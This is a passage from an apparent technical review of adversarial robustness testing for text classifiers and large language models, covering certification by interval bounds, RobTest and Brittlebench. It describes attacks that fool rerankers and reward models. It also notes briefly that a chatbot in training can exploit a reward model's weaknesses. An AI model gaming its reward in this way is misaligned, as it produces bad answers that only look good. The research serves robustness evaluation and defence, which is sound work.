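where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k letters out of m. With 205 such letters, there are 206 texts for one typo, 21,116 for two and 1,436,026 for three. These are the largest sets that Huang and colleagues report for SST reviews. For the longer AG News texts, they could not go beyond two typos.

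Zhang and colleagues ran into the same limit. Deleting up to four common words and replacing up to two words with synonyms in a 56-word text gives at most 68,002 texts, few enough for them to test. Deleting up to four characters and making one adjacent-key typo in a 300-character text gives 20,252,321,116, too many to test. At 10,000 texts a second, testing every variant of a single input would take about seven seconds in the first case and 23 days in the second.

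They kept the tests feasible by restricting the rules. On AG News, they allowed changes only in the first 30 or 35 characters, so an exhaustive accuracy of 60.1% measures robustness only to typos near the start of an article. The same model might fail on more articles if typos could occur anywhere. On SST2, they allowed letter changes anywhere in the text but applied each transformation at most once.

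Enumeration becomes infeasible without a limit on the number of changes, because the options for each word multiply. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed synonyms for every word at once, using a version of the substitutes from the genetic attack. The median IMDB review then has 10^31 possible variants, and the most for any review is 10^271.

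### Covering all the texts at once

Interval bounds can show that a model is right on every permitted text without running the model on each text. The program computes a range for every number inside the network, wide enough to include the value any permitted text would produce.

Suppose that the model represents a word by a single number, 0.10 for "movie" and 0.15 for "film". If the text may contain either word, the range is 0.10 to 0.15. A layer that doubles its input and adds 1 turns this into 1.20 to 1.30. A layer that multiplies by −2 and adds 1 gives 0.70 to 0.80, and the upper end now comes from "movie" instead of "film". For a weighted sum with weights aⱼ and a constant b, where each input lies between lⱼ and uⱼ, the lower end is

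Σ over aⱼ > 0 of aⱼlⱼ + Σ over aⱼ < 0 of aⱼuⱼ + b,

and exchanging lⱼ and uⱼ gives the upper end.

The program repeats this for each layer. If the lowest possible score of the correct label is above the highest possible score of every other label, no permitted text can change the answer. The program then certifies the input, and the certified accuracy is the share of inputs it certifies.

Giving each word its own range would allow all the words to change together. Huang and colleagues wanted to allow only δ changes, so they started from the texts with a single change. If x is the original text in numerical form and p is a text with one change, they computed the point

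x + δ(p − x),

which lies δ times as far from the original. Every text with up to δ changes lies among these points. With δ = 2, for example, let d₁ and d₂ be the effects of two changes in different places. The text with both changes lies exactly halfway between two of the points:

½(x + 2d₁) + ½(x + 2d₂) = x + d₁ + d₂.

A range that covers all the points therefore covers all the texts. The first layer must still process every point (205 in the largest SST case), but after that the program carries only the two ends of each range through the network. Huang and colleagues count this as two runs of the model, compared with up to 1,436,026 for enumeration.

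### What the bounds lose

The ranges also include combinations of numbers that no text produces. Suppose two permitted words are represented as (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the model answers "positive" when the sum of the two numbers minus 0.5 is above zero. Both words give 0.5, so the model answers "positive" for either. But the program tracks only the range of each number, 0 to 1. Those ranges also allow (0, 0), which represents neither word and gives −0.5. The program therefore computes a range from −0.5 to 1.5 and cannot certify the answer.

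Such errors build up from layer to layer. A failure to certify is therefore no evidence that the model fails. For the same set of permitted texts,

certified accuracy ≤ exhaustive accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

The table shows how much these can differ. The first two rows come from *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021), which allowed two common words to be deleted and two words to be replaced with synonyms in SST2 reviews, and used HotFlip as the attack. The other rows come from Jia and colleagues, who attacked 1,000 IMDB reviews with a genetic algorithm. Training on intervals teaches the model to keep its worst possible error small, as computed from the ranges.

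| Model and training | Certified accuracy | Exhaustive accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, ordinary training | 4.6% | 68.9% | 71.9% |
| LSTM, trained on intervals | 72.5% | 77.0% | 77.8% |
| Convolutional network, ordinary training | 0.1% | too many texts | 7.9% |
| Convolutional network, trained on random synonyms | 0.3% | too many texts | 35.2% |
| Convolutional network, trained on intervals | 74.2% | too many texts | 75.0% |

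The ordinary LSTM was right on every permitted version of 68.9% of the reviews, but the program could prove this for only 4.6%. Bounds are useful mainly for models trained to suit them. For the last model in the table, the bounds place the exhaustive accuracy between 74.2% and 75.0%, even though 10^31 versions of a review are too many to test. For the model trained on random synonyms, they place it between 0.3% and 35.2%.

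Jia and colleagues computed the bounds for 1,000 reviews in five seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours. But training the convolutional network on intervals lowered its ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81%.

The 2021 method also handles rules that change the length of a text, which the earlier interval methods could not. An LSTM reads a text word by word, so its internal state after "to the" is the same whether the next word is "movie" or "film". The method computes that state once and merges the states of different texts into one range. It certified 41.7% of the SST2 test set even when the rules allowed up to five duplicated words and five synonyms, which gives up to about 10^10 texts per review.

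Abad Rocamora and colleagues replaced intervals with a limit on how much any single edit can change the model's scores. If the correct label leads by a margin g, and inserting, deleting or replacing one character can reduce that margin by at most G, the model is safe against at least g/G edits, rounded down. For example, if g is 2.3 and G is 1, the model is safe against at least two edits. Computing this takes only one run of the model.

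For the AG News model with the highest ordinary accuracy, 74.8%, this method certified 38.8% of the texts against one edit, and interval bounds certified 29.1%. Testing every allowed text gave an accuracy of 62.1%. With two edits, testing every text took too long. The new method certified 13.9% of the texts, and accuracy under attack was 46.5%, so the true figure could lie anywhere between the two.

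Neither this method nor the one by Huang and colleagues works for transformers, the type of network behind BERT and today's large language models. One obstacle is that most transformers first group letters into word fragments, so a single typo can change several inputs. Other researchers have certified transformers against synonym substitutions, where this problem doesn't arise in the same way.

### Training on what the search finds

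Researchers often train models on perturbed texts to make them more robust, and exhaustive accuracy checks the result more strictly than another attack would. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the perturbed texts. The simplest adds a random permitted text for each training example, and another adds the worst text that HotFlip finds.

Their own method splits the rules into two groups. It searches swaps, deletions, insertions and duplications, either with HotFlip or by trying every possibility, and keeps the two most damaging texts. It then uses intervals to cover the typos and synonyms around each one. The table gives exhaustive accuracies for three of the nine combinations of model and rules, and the average gain over ordinary training for all nine.

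| Perturbations used in training | AG News: two swaps, two typos | SST2: one swap, one typo | SST2: two duplicated words, two synonyms | Average gain, all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 23.0% | 47.9% | |
| Random | 68.2% | 28.2% | 49.7% | 5.7 points |
| HotFlip | 84.9% | 34.8% | 56.0% | 13.6 points |
| HotFlip and intervals | 86.4% | 35.2% | 57.7% | 16.0 points |
| Enumeration and intervals | 86.8% | 48.7% | 62.7% | 21.4 points |

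On SST2 with one swap and one typo, enumeration and intervals raised exhaustive accuracy by 25.7 points. The paper reports 15.7 because of a subtraction error, which also lowers its reported average gain to 20.3.

The last two rows differ only in how the program searched, so they show what enumeration adds. On AG News it added almost nothing, because training with HotFlip already brought exhaustive accuracy close to ordinary accuracy. On the SST2 letter changes it added 13.5 points to exhaustive accuracy, though the model's ordinary accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 77.0% after ordinary training. Intervals alone gave a similar exhaustive accuracy, 47.0%, but lowered ordinary accuracy to 58.8%.

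Training against an attack also makes that attack a worse measure of robustness. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues with up to three typos, HotFlip training raised accuracy under HotFlip from 36.5% to 74.9%, but exhaustive accuracy rose only from 10.3% to 25.8%. The model had learned to resist the changes HotFlip finds, much as BiDAF had learned to resist AddSent. A model trained on intervals scored 73.1% on both measures, but its ordinary accuracy was 74.2% instead of 79.8%.

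Ebrahimi and colleagues tested their defence only with HotFlip. Training on HotFlip's perturbations lowered the attack's success rate from 98.2% to 69.3%, while training on random letter changes lowered it only to 95.6%. Without an exhaustive test, nobody can tell how much of that improvement would remain under a better search.

The gains in robustness sometimes extend to more changes of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues used enumeration and intervals to train a model on up to two deletions of common words and two synonym substitutions. When they raised the limit on deletions from one to four, the model's exhaustive accuracy fell by only 1.1 points. A model trained on duplicated words lost 11.4 points when the limit on duplications rose by the same amount.

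### Changes outside the rules

A certificate against typos doesn't protect against an added sentence, because it covers only the texts that the typo rules allow. Training on perturbations might still help by making a model more robust in general. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested this in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* on three kinds of model that score texts. Retrievers find passages that match a search query, rerankers put those passages in a better order, and reward models rate a chatbot's answers, usually to train it.

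In one group of attacks, a search edits an irrelevant passage or a bad answer until it outscores a good one. The edits are simple changes to letters and words, HotFlip replacements, or words that a language model suggests. In the other group, the attacker inserts text. One such attack adds an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage, which should not raise the passage's score, and succeeds if the score rises. The table gives results for the rerankers.

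| Reranker's training | Average steps HotFlip needed | Success of inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62 | 21.1% |
| Simple edits | 106 | 23.0% |
| HotFlip replacements | 178 | 21.8% |
| Inserted text | 52 | 0.2% |
| Combined | 151 | 0.3% |

Training the reranker on HotFlip replacements nearly tripled the number of steps HotFlip needed, but inserted sentences worked as well as before. Training it on inserted text almost eliminated the failures from inserted sentences but made it slightly easier to attack with HotFlip. The retrievers showed a similar pattern. Reward models were a partial exception, since training on inserted text also raised the number of steps HotFlip needed, from 94 to 142.

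The combined training also included small random shifts in the model's internal representation of words, adjusted to increase its error. This combined training usually gave the broadest protection, and it had a practical benefit for reward models. A chatbot in training can act like an attacker because it learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including bad answers that exploit the reward model's weaknesses. Tamber and colleagues trained chatbots with both kinds of reward model and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to compare their answers. In one setting, Gemini rated the chatbot trained with the more robust reward model higher in 46% of comparisons and the other chatbot higher in 40%.

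None of the training methods stopped a long search. Tamber and colleagues allowed HotFlip up to 512 steps with 256 candidates each, and it still succeeded in 94.5% of its attacks on the reranker with combined training. They also found that a smaller search budget can make the same models look more robust than they are.

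## RobTest: rule-based and score-guided perturbation side by side

Comparisons between attacks and stress tests usually change several things at once, such as the kind of edit, the constraints and the texts. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) came closer to changing only one in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, where they perturbed the same texts in the same ways under two settings. In one setting, fixed rules set the edits without using the model, while in the other, the model's confidence scores determined which words to alter. For typos in film reviews, guidance made the typical altered text far more harmful to the model's performance, but the unguided rules caused a failure on almost twice as many reviews.

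### Eight kinds of perturbation

RobTest, the software behind the experiment, has eight kinds of perturbation. The examples all start from the sentence "I watch a smart, sweet and playful romantic comedy."

| Level | Kind | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Typo | Deletes, inserts, replaces, swaps or repeats a letter | "swet adn playful" |
| Letters | Glyph | Uses lookalike characters | "ŝmârt" |
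| Letters | Phonetic | Respells a word so that it sounds similar | "wotch" |
| Words | Synonym | Takes a substitute from WordNet or HowNet | "playful" becomes "naughty" |
| Words | Contextual | Takes a word that a language model predicts for the gap | "comedy" becomes "teleplay" |
| Words | Inflection | Changes the grammatical form | "watch" becomes "watched" |
| Sentence | Syntax | Rewrites the sentence with a different structure | "In my eyes will be a witty, sweet romantic comedy." |
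| Sentence | Distraction | Adds irrelevant text at the end | "True is not False." |

The three kinds of letter-level perturbation each have two versions. The "general" version imitates ordinary users and makes at most one edit per word, while the "malicious" version imitates an attacker and has no such limit. With the other five kinds, this makes eleven tests.

Each test runs at seven perturbation degrees, from 0.05 to 0.6, which set how much of the text changes. For malicious letter edits, the degree is the number of edited characters divided by the length of the text. For general letter edits and for word substitutions, it is the share of words changed. For sentence-level edits, it is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the original and changed sentences, which a separate model computes.

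Degrees are therefore comparable only within one kind of perturbation, because the same degree can mean very different amounts of change in different kinds. The example sentence has 51 characters and nine words, so deleting one letter from each of two words gives a degree of 2/51, or 0.04, in the malicious test and 2/9, or 0.22, in the general one.

Chen and colleagues tested RoBERTa base and large on 1,000 texts each from SST-2 (film reviews), AG News (news articles), and Jigsaw (online comments in which the model has to detect abuse). They generated at least 100 altered versions of each text at each degree, so one test at one degree needs at least 100,000 unguided queries per model and dataset.

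In the score-guided setting, the program ranks words much as TextFooler does, except that it masks each word instead of deleting it. It then uses a greedy search to alter the most important words. RobTest can also rank words by gradients, but pilot experiments showed no advantage, so Chen and colleagues left that setting out.

### More harmful typos, fewer broken reviews

The table shows the results for RoBERTa-base on SST-2 with malicious typos at a degree of 0.05. The model classified 95.3% of the unaltered reviews correctly.

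| How the program chose the typos | Average-case score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 90.1% | 35.5% |
| Guided by confidence scores | 71.7% | 66.3% |

Guidance raised the share of altered reviews that the model got wrong from 9.9% to 28.3%. But the unguided typos caused at least one failure on 64.5% of the reviews, while the guided typos did so on only 33.7%.

Chen and colleagues suggest that this happens "probably because" guided typos fall only on certain important words, which limits the search space. They did not test this explanation, but the scores fit it. Dividing the share of failing versions by the share of broken reviews shows that a broken review failed on about 15% of its unguided versions and 84% of its guided ones. If the guided versions of a review all have typos in the same few words, they are nearly identical, so testing a hundred of them reveals little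 more than testing one.

Suppose a model's prediction for a review depends mainly on the word "brilliant", but one particular typo in "plot" also makes the prediction wrong. A score-guided program keeps misspelling "brilliant" and may never change "plot", while a program that places typos at random will probably produce the typo in "plot" eventually.

The same reversal appears across most of the experiment. Syntax has no guided version, which leaves ten tests for each combination of the two models and three datasets. At a degree of 0.05, the unguided edits gave the lower worst-case score in 54 of these 60 comparisons, while the guided edits gave the lower average in 57. The paper's detailed results are unlabeled, but judging by their order, all six exceptions to the worst-case pattern are distraction tests. For RoBERTa-base on SST-2, the worst-case score for distraction was 84.4% without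 guidance and 69.6% with it. This also fits the explanation, because adding text at the end doesn't change the original words, so concentrating on important words doesn't exclude any possible edits. However, the paper doesn't describe how guidance works for added text.

The exact figures may not be reliable. On AG News, with malicious typos at a degree of 0.1, RoBERTa-base has a guided average of 65.2% and a guided worst-case score of 71.1%. A worst-case score can't be higher than the average over the same texts, so either the two scores come from different texts or one of them is wrong. The documentation for thunlp's *RobTest* toolkit lists "average" and "worst" as separate options, so the guided worst-case score may rest on fewer versions than the unguided one, which would exaggerate the reversal. The film-review results contain no such contradiction. The syntax results for RoBERTa-base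 also appear to contain a copying error, because twelve scores for AG News repeat those for SST-2, shifted by one degree.

The results also depend on how many altered versions of each review are tried. With one version per review, guidance would break about 28% of the reviews and the fixed rules about 10%. With 100 versions, the fixed rules break more reviews than guidance does, and with 1,000 their worst-case score could only stay the same or fall further. Users can set this number in the toolkit, so a worst-case score from RobTest means little unless the number is reported with it.

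The experiment compares random typos with one kind of guidance, and a different search might beat both. For example, it could try the important words first and then place its remaining typos at random. In word-substitution experiments by Berger and colleagues, random sampling and deletion ranking both succeeded on 18.7% of SNLI pairs. But the random method still used the model's scores to decide which changes to keep, and unlike the ranked search, it could change the same word more than once.

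### Failures cluster on certain texts

The unguided scores also show that failures are unevenly spread across reviews. If every altered review had the same independent 9.9% chance of failing, about 0.003% of reviews (0.901^100) would have survived 100 tries, but 35.5% did.

A small part of this gap comes from reviews that RoBERTa-base misclassified before any change. These were 4.7% of the reviews, and the model probably got most of their altered versions wrong too. If it got all of them wrong, it misclassified about 5.5% of the altered versions of the remaining reviews. With independent errors, about 0.4% of these remaining reviews would have survived, compared with the 37% that did.

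The explanation is that some reviews are much harder to break than others. Suppose that the reviews' failure rates range evenly from 0 to 20%, with an average of 10%. The share that survives n tries is then the average of (1 − p)^n over that range:

(1 − 0.8^(n+1)) / (0.2 × (n + 1)).

For n = 100 this is about 5%, compared with 0.003% if every review had a failure rate of exactly 10%. To reach 35.5%, even more reviews would need failure rates close to zero.

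*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) analyses the same mathematics for models that get many attempts at solving a problem. For a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average of this chance over many problems can shrink much more slowly if enough problems have success rates near zero. Texts that are hard to break have the same effect in a perturbation test.

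Newer models' failures also cluster on certain questions. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, Qwen3-32B failed on 193 of 2,394 rewrites, six for each of 399 multiple-choice questions. If the failures had been independent, they would have affected about 158 questions, but they affected only 93. Google's Gemma 4 31B was fragile on some of the same questions, with a rank correlation of 0.44. Some of the rewrites may have changed the task, since an automatic check of a sample rejected three of the six types. That probably doesn't explain the failures, because Qwen3-32B failed on 8.6% of the rewrites that passed the check and 7.4% of those that didn't.

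A text that resists one kind of change may still be vulnerable to another. In *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, Raina and Gales (2023) measured the smallest change an attack needed to fool a model on each film review or tweet. They ranked the texts by this measure separately for TextFooler and BAE. The two rankings hardly agreed, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.17 for the three models tested.

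Raina and Gales also ran four attacks on BERT with film reviews. Each attack alone fooled the model on 64% to 81% of the texts it had classified correctly, and at least one of the four fooled it on 96.1%. If the attacks had succeeded independently of each other, about 0.3% of the texts would have survived all four, but 3.9% did. Still, most texts that survived one attack failed under another. Raina and Gales attribute this to the attacks' different constraints, which allow different substitutes for the same text.

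This limits what a tester can learn from fragile texts. Raina and Gales trained small networks to recognise the texts most vulnerable to TextFooler. On an unseen model, the networks detected vulnerable film reviews with an F1 of 0.46, compared with 0.24 for a method based on the model's own confidence. For BAE, the networks did no better than the confidence-based method.

### Which failures people accepted

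A worst-case score over 100 or more versions is meaningful only if the versions the model gets wrong are valid. Chen and colleagues had three people judge 50 successful perturbations for each test and degree, and took the majority verdict. A text was valid if it kept its original label and the part that determines the label kept its meaning. They report that on average only 25.5% of contextual substitutions, 20.0% of synonym substitutions and 31.5% of typo attacks were valid. Earlier human studies also found most word substitutions invalid.

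The averages hide large differences between degrees. The table shows the share of valid texts for six of the tests.

| Degree | Malicious typos | General typos | Synonyms | Contextual | Inflection | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 96% | 100% | 44% | 46% | 100% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 100% | 32% | 44% | 100% | 94% |
| 0.3 | 26% | 100% | 20% | 32% | 100% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 82% | 14% | 20% | 98% | 82% |
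| 0.8 | 2% | 64% | 14% | 6% | 98% | 64% |

The reported averages seem to cover only degrees 0.1 to 0.8, which average 25.5%, 20.0% and 32%. The low figure for typos therefore combines light typos that people accepted almost every time with text so damaged they could hardly read it.

For malicious typos at a degree of 0.05, almost all the failing texts were valid, so most of the failures behind the 35.5% are probably real errors. At a degree of 0.3, the unguided worst-case score is only 0.4%, but people judged about three quarters of the failing texts invalid, so the score is weak evidence of how the model handles readable reviews. For synonyms, more than half of the failing texts were invalid even at the lowest degree.

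Chen and colleagues also compared the perturbation degree with three automatic checks that attacks often use: grammar errors, sentence similarity, and perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. People's judgements of validity matched the perturbation degree more consistently than they matched any of the three checks. The automatic checks may reject "asks you to takke these great leaps of faith" because of the typo, although readers can still understand it.

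### One score from seven degrees

Because lightly altered texts are more often valid, Chen and colleagues give them more weight in the final score. They take the scores θ₁ to θₙ in order from the highest degree to the lowest, set V₁ = θ₁, and compute

V_t = βV_{t−1} + (1 − β)θ_t,

with β = 0.5. Each step averages the running score with the score at the next lower degree. For unguided malicious typos on SST-2, the worst-case scores of RoBERTa-base give:

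| Degree | Worst-case score (θ) | Running score (V) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 1.19 |
| 0.1 | 13.5 | 7.34 |
| 0.05 | 35.5 | 21.42 |

The last step is 0.5 × 7.34 + 0.5 × 35.5 = 21.42, which the paper reports as 21.4. The lowest degree gets half the weight in the final score, degree 0.1 gets a quarter and degree 0.2 gets an eighth. A plain average of the seven scores would be 7.4, mostly because of low scores on heavily damaged texts that people would reject.

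The final score depends heavily on β. Chen and colleagues recommend putting more emphasis on heavily altered texts for high-stakes uses, and they write that a smaller β does this. In their formula, however, a smaller β puts less emphasis on those texts. The final score would be 30.6 with β = 0.2 and 9.6 with β = 0.8, so a tester who followed the advice would make the model look more robust in high-stakes uses, where the test should be stricter.

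The weights also don't reflect the differences between kinds of perturbation. Synonyms at a degree of 0.05 get half the weight in their test, although only 44% of the failing texts were valid. Inflections at a degree of 0.6 get only 1/64, although nearly all of the failing texts were probably valid. Chen and colleagues propose using the human ratings as weights instead, but did not try it.

### RoBERTa and newer models

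Both models in the experiment belong to one family from 2019, and in all three tasks the model assigns a single label. The results therefore can't show whether unguided edits would also break more inputs for a large language model, or in a task such as reading comprehension, where the answer may depend on one name or number.

Even which of the two RoBERTa models is more robust depends on the task. On SST-2, the larger model was more robust in every test. On Jigsaw, with malicious typos at a degree of 0.05, the smaller model had the better worst-case score without guidance (54.6% against 51.9%), but the larger one did better with guidance (80.1% against 76.8%). With 1,000 texts, gaps of about three points could be due to chance.

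Recent typo tests cover newer models but mostly report averages. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six language models on French texts and found that its stronger keyboard-typo setting lowered accuracy by 0.89 to 4.02 points. Within each model family, the larger models lost less accuracy under strong perturbations.

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on working out what a user wants from a short request. Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate on unaltered requests, at 71.8%, but typos lowered its accuracy almost nine times as much as they lowered that of the company's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which lost only 1.3 points. If two such closely related models can differ this much, results for RoBERTa don't reliably show how other models will perform.

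That test gave each of its 500 requests a single random set of typos. With one version per text, the average-case and worst-case scores are the same, so the test can't show how many requests would fail at least once if users typed them in 100 different ways. On film reviews, RoBERTa-base lost only 5.2 points on average from unguided typos, but for almost two thirds of the reviews, at least one version made the model fail.

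## Brittlebench: perturbing the prompts of large language models

Large language models receive each task as a prompt, which contains the question and any instructions. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied a fixed set of perturbations to the prompts of eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Every model lost accuracy, and changes to the surface of the text, such as typos and stray spaces, usually lowered it more than paraphrases did.

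### Fifteen ways to change a question

Brittlebench is a rule-based stress test with four groups of perturbations:

- **Word-level changes:** typos, deleted common words, merged words, split words, spaces around punctuation, and runs of extra spaces inside the text.
- **Padding:** five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- **Added context:** a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
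- **Paraphrases:** GPT-4o rewrites the question with different words, with a different sentence structure, or however it likes.

Some of these changes are heavy. At the standard setting, the typo program selects each word with a probability of one half.

Romanou and colleagues count a change as meaning-preserving if the expected answer stays the same and the question still holds the information needed to find it. They had GPT-5 check 2,400 questions altered by the four riskiest word-level changes, and it found five faults. It agreed with human experts 94% of the time. The faults occurred where an edit damaged a critical phrase, for example by splitting "greater than". This check shows that the answer can still be found, but people might also make more mistakes on a question with typos in half its words.

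### What the changes cost

The table gives results on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, which covers many subjects, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. Each loss is in percentage points and is for the most damaging perturbation in the group.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
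| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | none |

Runs of extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy the most, from 78.6% to 72.2%. Deleting common words lowered it by 4.6 points, and typos lowered it by 4.3.

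The gap between word-level changes and paraphrases looks larger in the table than it is, because the table shows the worst of six changes in one group and the worst of three in the other. Averaging the losses within each group leaves a gap for Claude (3.2 versus 0.1 points) but nearly removes it for GPT-5 (5.5 versus 5.0 points).

Paraphrasing may also look harmless because a language model wrote the paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's rewriting may standardise the wording and make questions easier. All three kinds of paraphrase improved the accuracy of both Llama 3.1 models. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before answering and found substantial losses when people rewrote the queries.

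*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) argues that different types of perturbation are largely equivalent sources of noise. The results by Romanou and colleagues don't fit this claim well. Typos lowered every model's score by 4.3 to 9.3 points, while spaces around punctuation lowered no model's score by more than 3.7 points, and most models lost almost nothing.

### Wrong answers and unreadable answers

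The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to about 21%, matches a single result in the table. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 43.5% to 21.9%. When the prompt included solved examples, the same change cut accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%.

Random guessing scores about 25% on questions with four options. A model that merely misunderstood the questions would rarely score as low as 10.7%, so many of these failures are probably answers that the scoring program couldn't read, because it accepts an answer only if the model puts the letter between two prescribed markers. Such failures would still be a problem for a user whose software depends on that format, but they would be formatting errors rather than the wrong answers that a low benchmark score suggests.

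Part of Claude's loss may also come from answers the program couldn't extract. In a follow-up test with typos, deleted words and extra spaces, Romanou and colleagues left out the questions with such answers. Claude lost 2.8 points, compared with an average of 5.1 for the same three changes in the main results. The follow-up also pooled all the questions instead of averaging over benchmarks, so the comparison is only suggestive. Having Claude reason step by step before answering reduced the loss slightly, to 2.4 points.

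On HumanEval, a programming test, word-level changes lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model often copied the altered words into its code, writing "numbe r" where the program needed "number", which makes the code fail even when its logic is right.

The newest models in the main test are from 2025. Romanou and colleagues also tried 12 of the perturbations on three smaller models (Phi-4-mini, Gemma 3 4B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model) and found broadly similar weaknesses. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and several Gemini 4 models on variants of simple prompts, but did not use the Brittlebench perturbations.

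### When a typo reorders the ranking

A single perturbation changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. The rankings are more stable than this makes them sound, because six models form 15 pairs and a swap in any pair counts as a change. If the pairs swapped independently, a 6% chance for each would produce the 63%. Models with nearly equal scores can also change places by chance.

The rank correlation, which is 1 when the order stays the same, is more informative. Swapping two neighbours among six models gives 0.94. The average correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, which hardly changed the ranking, but 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks. Quotation marks lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 16.5 points but Qwen3-32B's by only 4.6, which is enough to reverse many comparisons with other models.

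### Separating brittleness from difficulty

A model may fail on an altered question because of the alteration, or because it would have failed on any version. Romanou and colleagues separate the two with a standard rule about variance. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the question and P the perturbation. Then

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)].

The first part is large when the model gets some questions right in nearly every version and others wrong in nearly every version. The second is large when its answers to the same question change between versions. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total.

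In a simple example, a model answers many versions of each of three questions. It always gets the first right, always gets the second wrong, and gets half the versions of the third right. Its overall accuracy is 50%, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The shares of correct answers for the three questions are 1, 0 and 0.5, and their variance is about 0.167. The remaining 0.083 comes from the third question. It is 33% of the total variance, so the brittleness score is 33%.

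For most of the open models, about half of the variance came from the perturbations. For the commercial models, the share was smaller but still above a quarter.

The brittleness score measures how a model's failures cluster, as they did on certain film reviews in RobTest, rather than how often the model fails. A model that fails on a random 2% of the versions of every question is right 98% of the time but scores 100%, because every question is equally hard for it. The model in the three-question example is right only half the time and scores 33%.

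MMLU and GPQA had brittleness scores above 50%. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have already learned most of this material, so their remaining errors depend on the wording. Guessing could also produce high brittleness, especially on GPQA, because a model that hasn't learned the answer may pick a different option whenever the text changes.

The choice of perturbations also matters, because harsher edits automatically raise the score. When Romanou and colleagues applied two changes in a row to MMLU questions, some pairs lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by about 45%, and reversing the order could give a very different result.

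### Random answers that look like brittleness

Most chatbots choose each word partly at random, so they can answer the same prompt differently each time. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at temperature 0 the model should always choose the most probable next word.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly, whatever the wording. If a tester runs the original and a perturbed version once each, the results will differ in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases, although the perturbation has no effect. If the tester tries ten perturbed versions, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. An attack on this model would therefore have a high measured success rate even though none of its edits made the model less accurate.

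Some researchers therefore turn off random sampling. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) does this for the model that answers questions, so that errors come from the paraphrases and not from chance. This removes the main source of randomness, but *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites earlier findings that answers can vary even in settings that should be deterministic.

*WatchPoint* (2026) gives an example from web programming. Its experiments included two runs at temperature 0 that should have been identical up to the first attempt at each task. Of 980 tasks, 113 (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in the other. With a second model, the results differed on 12.7% of tasks.

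The remedy is to run every version several times, including the original. If a model gets the original right in nine runs out of ten and the altered version right in nine out of ten, the edit probably did little. If the altered version succeeds in only three runs, the edit is probably to blame. With R as the run, the variance then has three parts:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_{P,R}[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(E_R[Y | D, P])] + E_{D,P}[Var_R(Y | D, P)].

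The first part is the difficulty of the questions, the second is the effect of the perturbations, and the third is the randomness between runs of the same text. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so their brittleness scores include this randomness as well as the effect of the perturbations. They therefore treat the scores as upper limits on that effect. They ran Claude at temperature 0, which should have reduced the randomness but may not have removed it.

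This problem affects average accuracy much less. On 1,000 questions, a model with a 90% chance of answering each correctly would change its result on about 180 of them between two runs, but the gains and losses would nearly cancel, and its accuracy would typically move by about one point. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* reports similar accuracies across three runs at a temperature of 0.7, with differences much smaller than the drop from rewritten queries. Losses of six or nine points in Brittlebench are therefore unlikely to be noise. Noise affects a worst-case score much more, because one answer that is wrong by chance counts as a failure for the whole question.

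Repeated runs don't remove the uncertainty from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this uncertainty from the randomness in the answers and recommends comparing results question by question to detect smaller differences.

### Right sixteen times in a row

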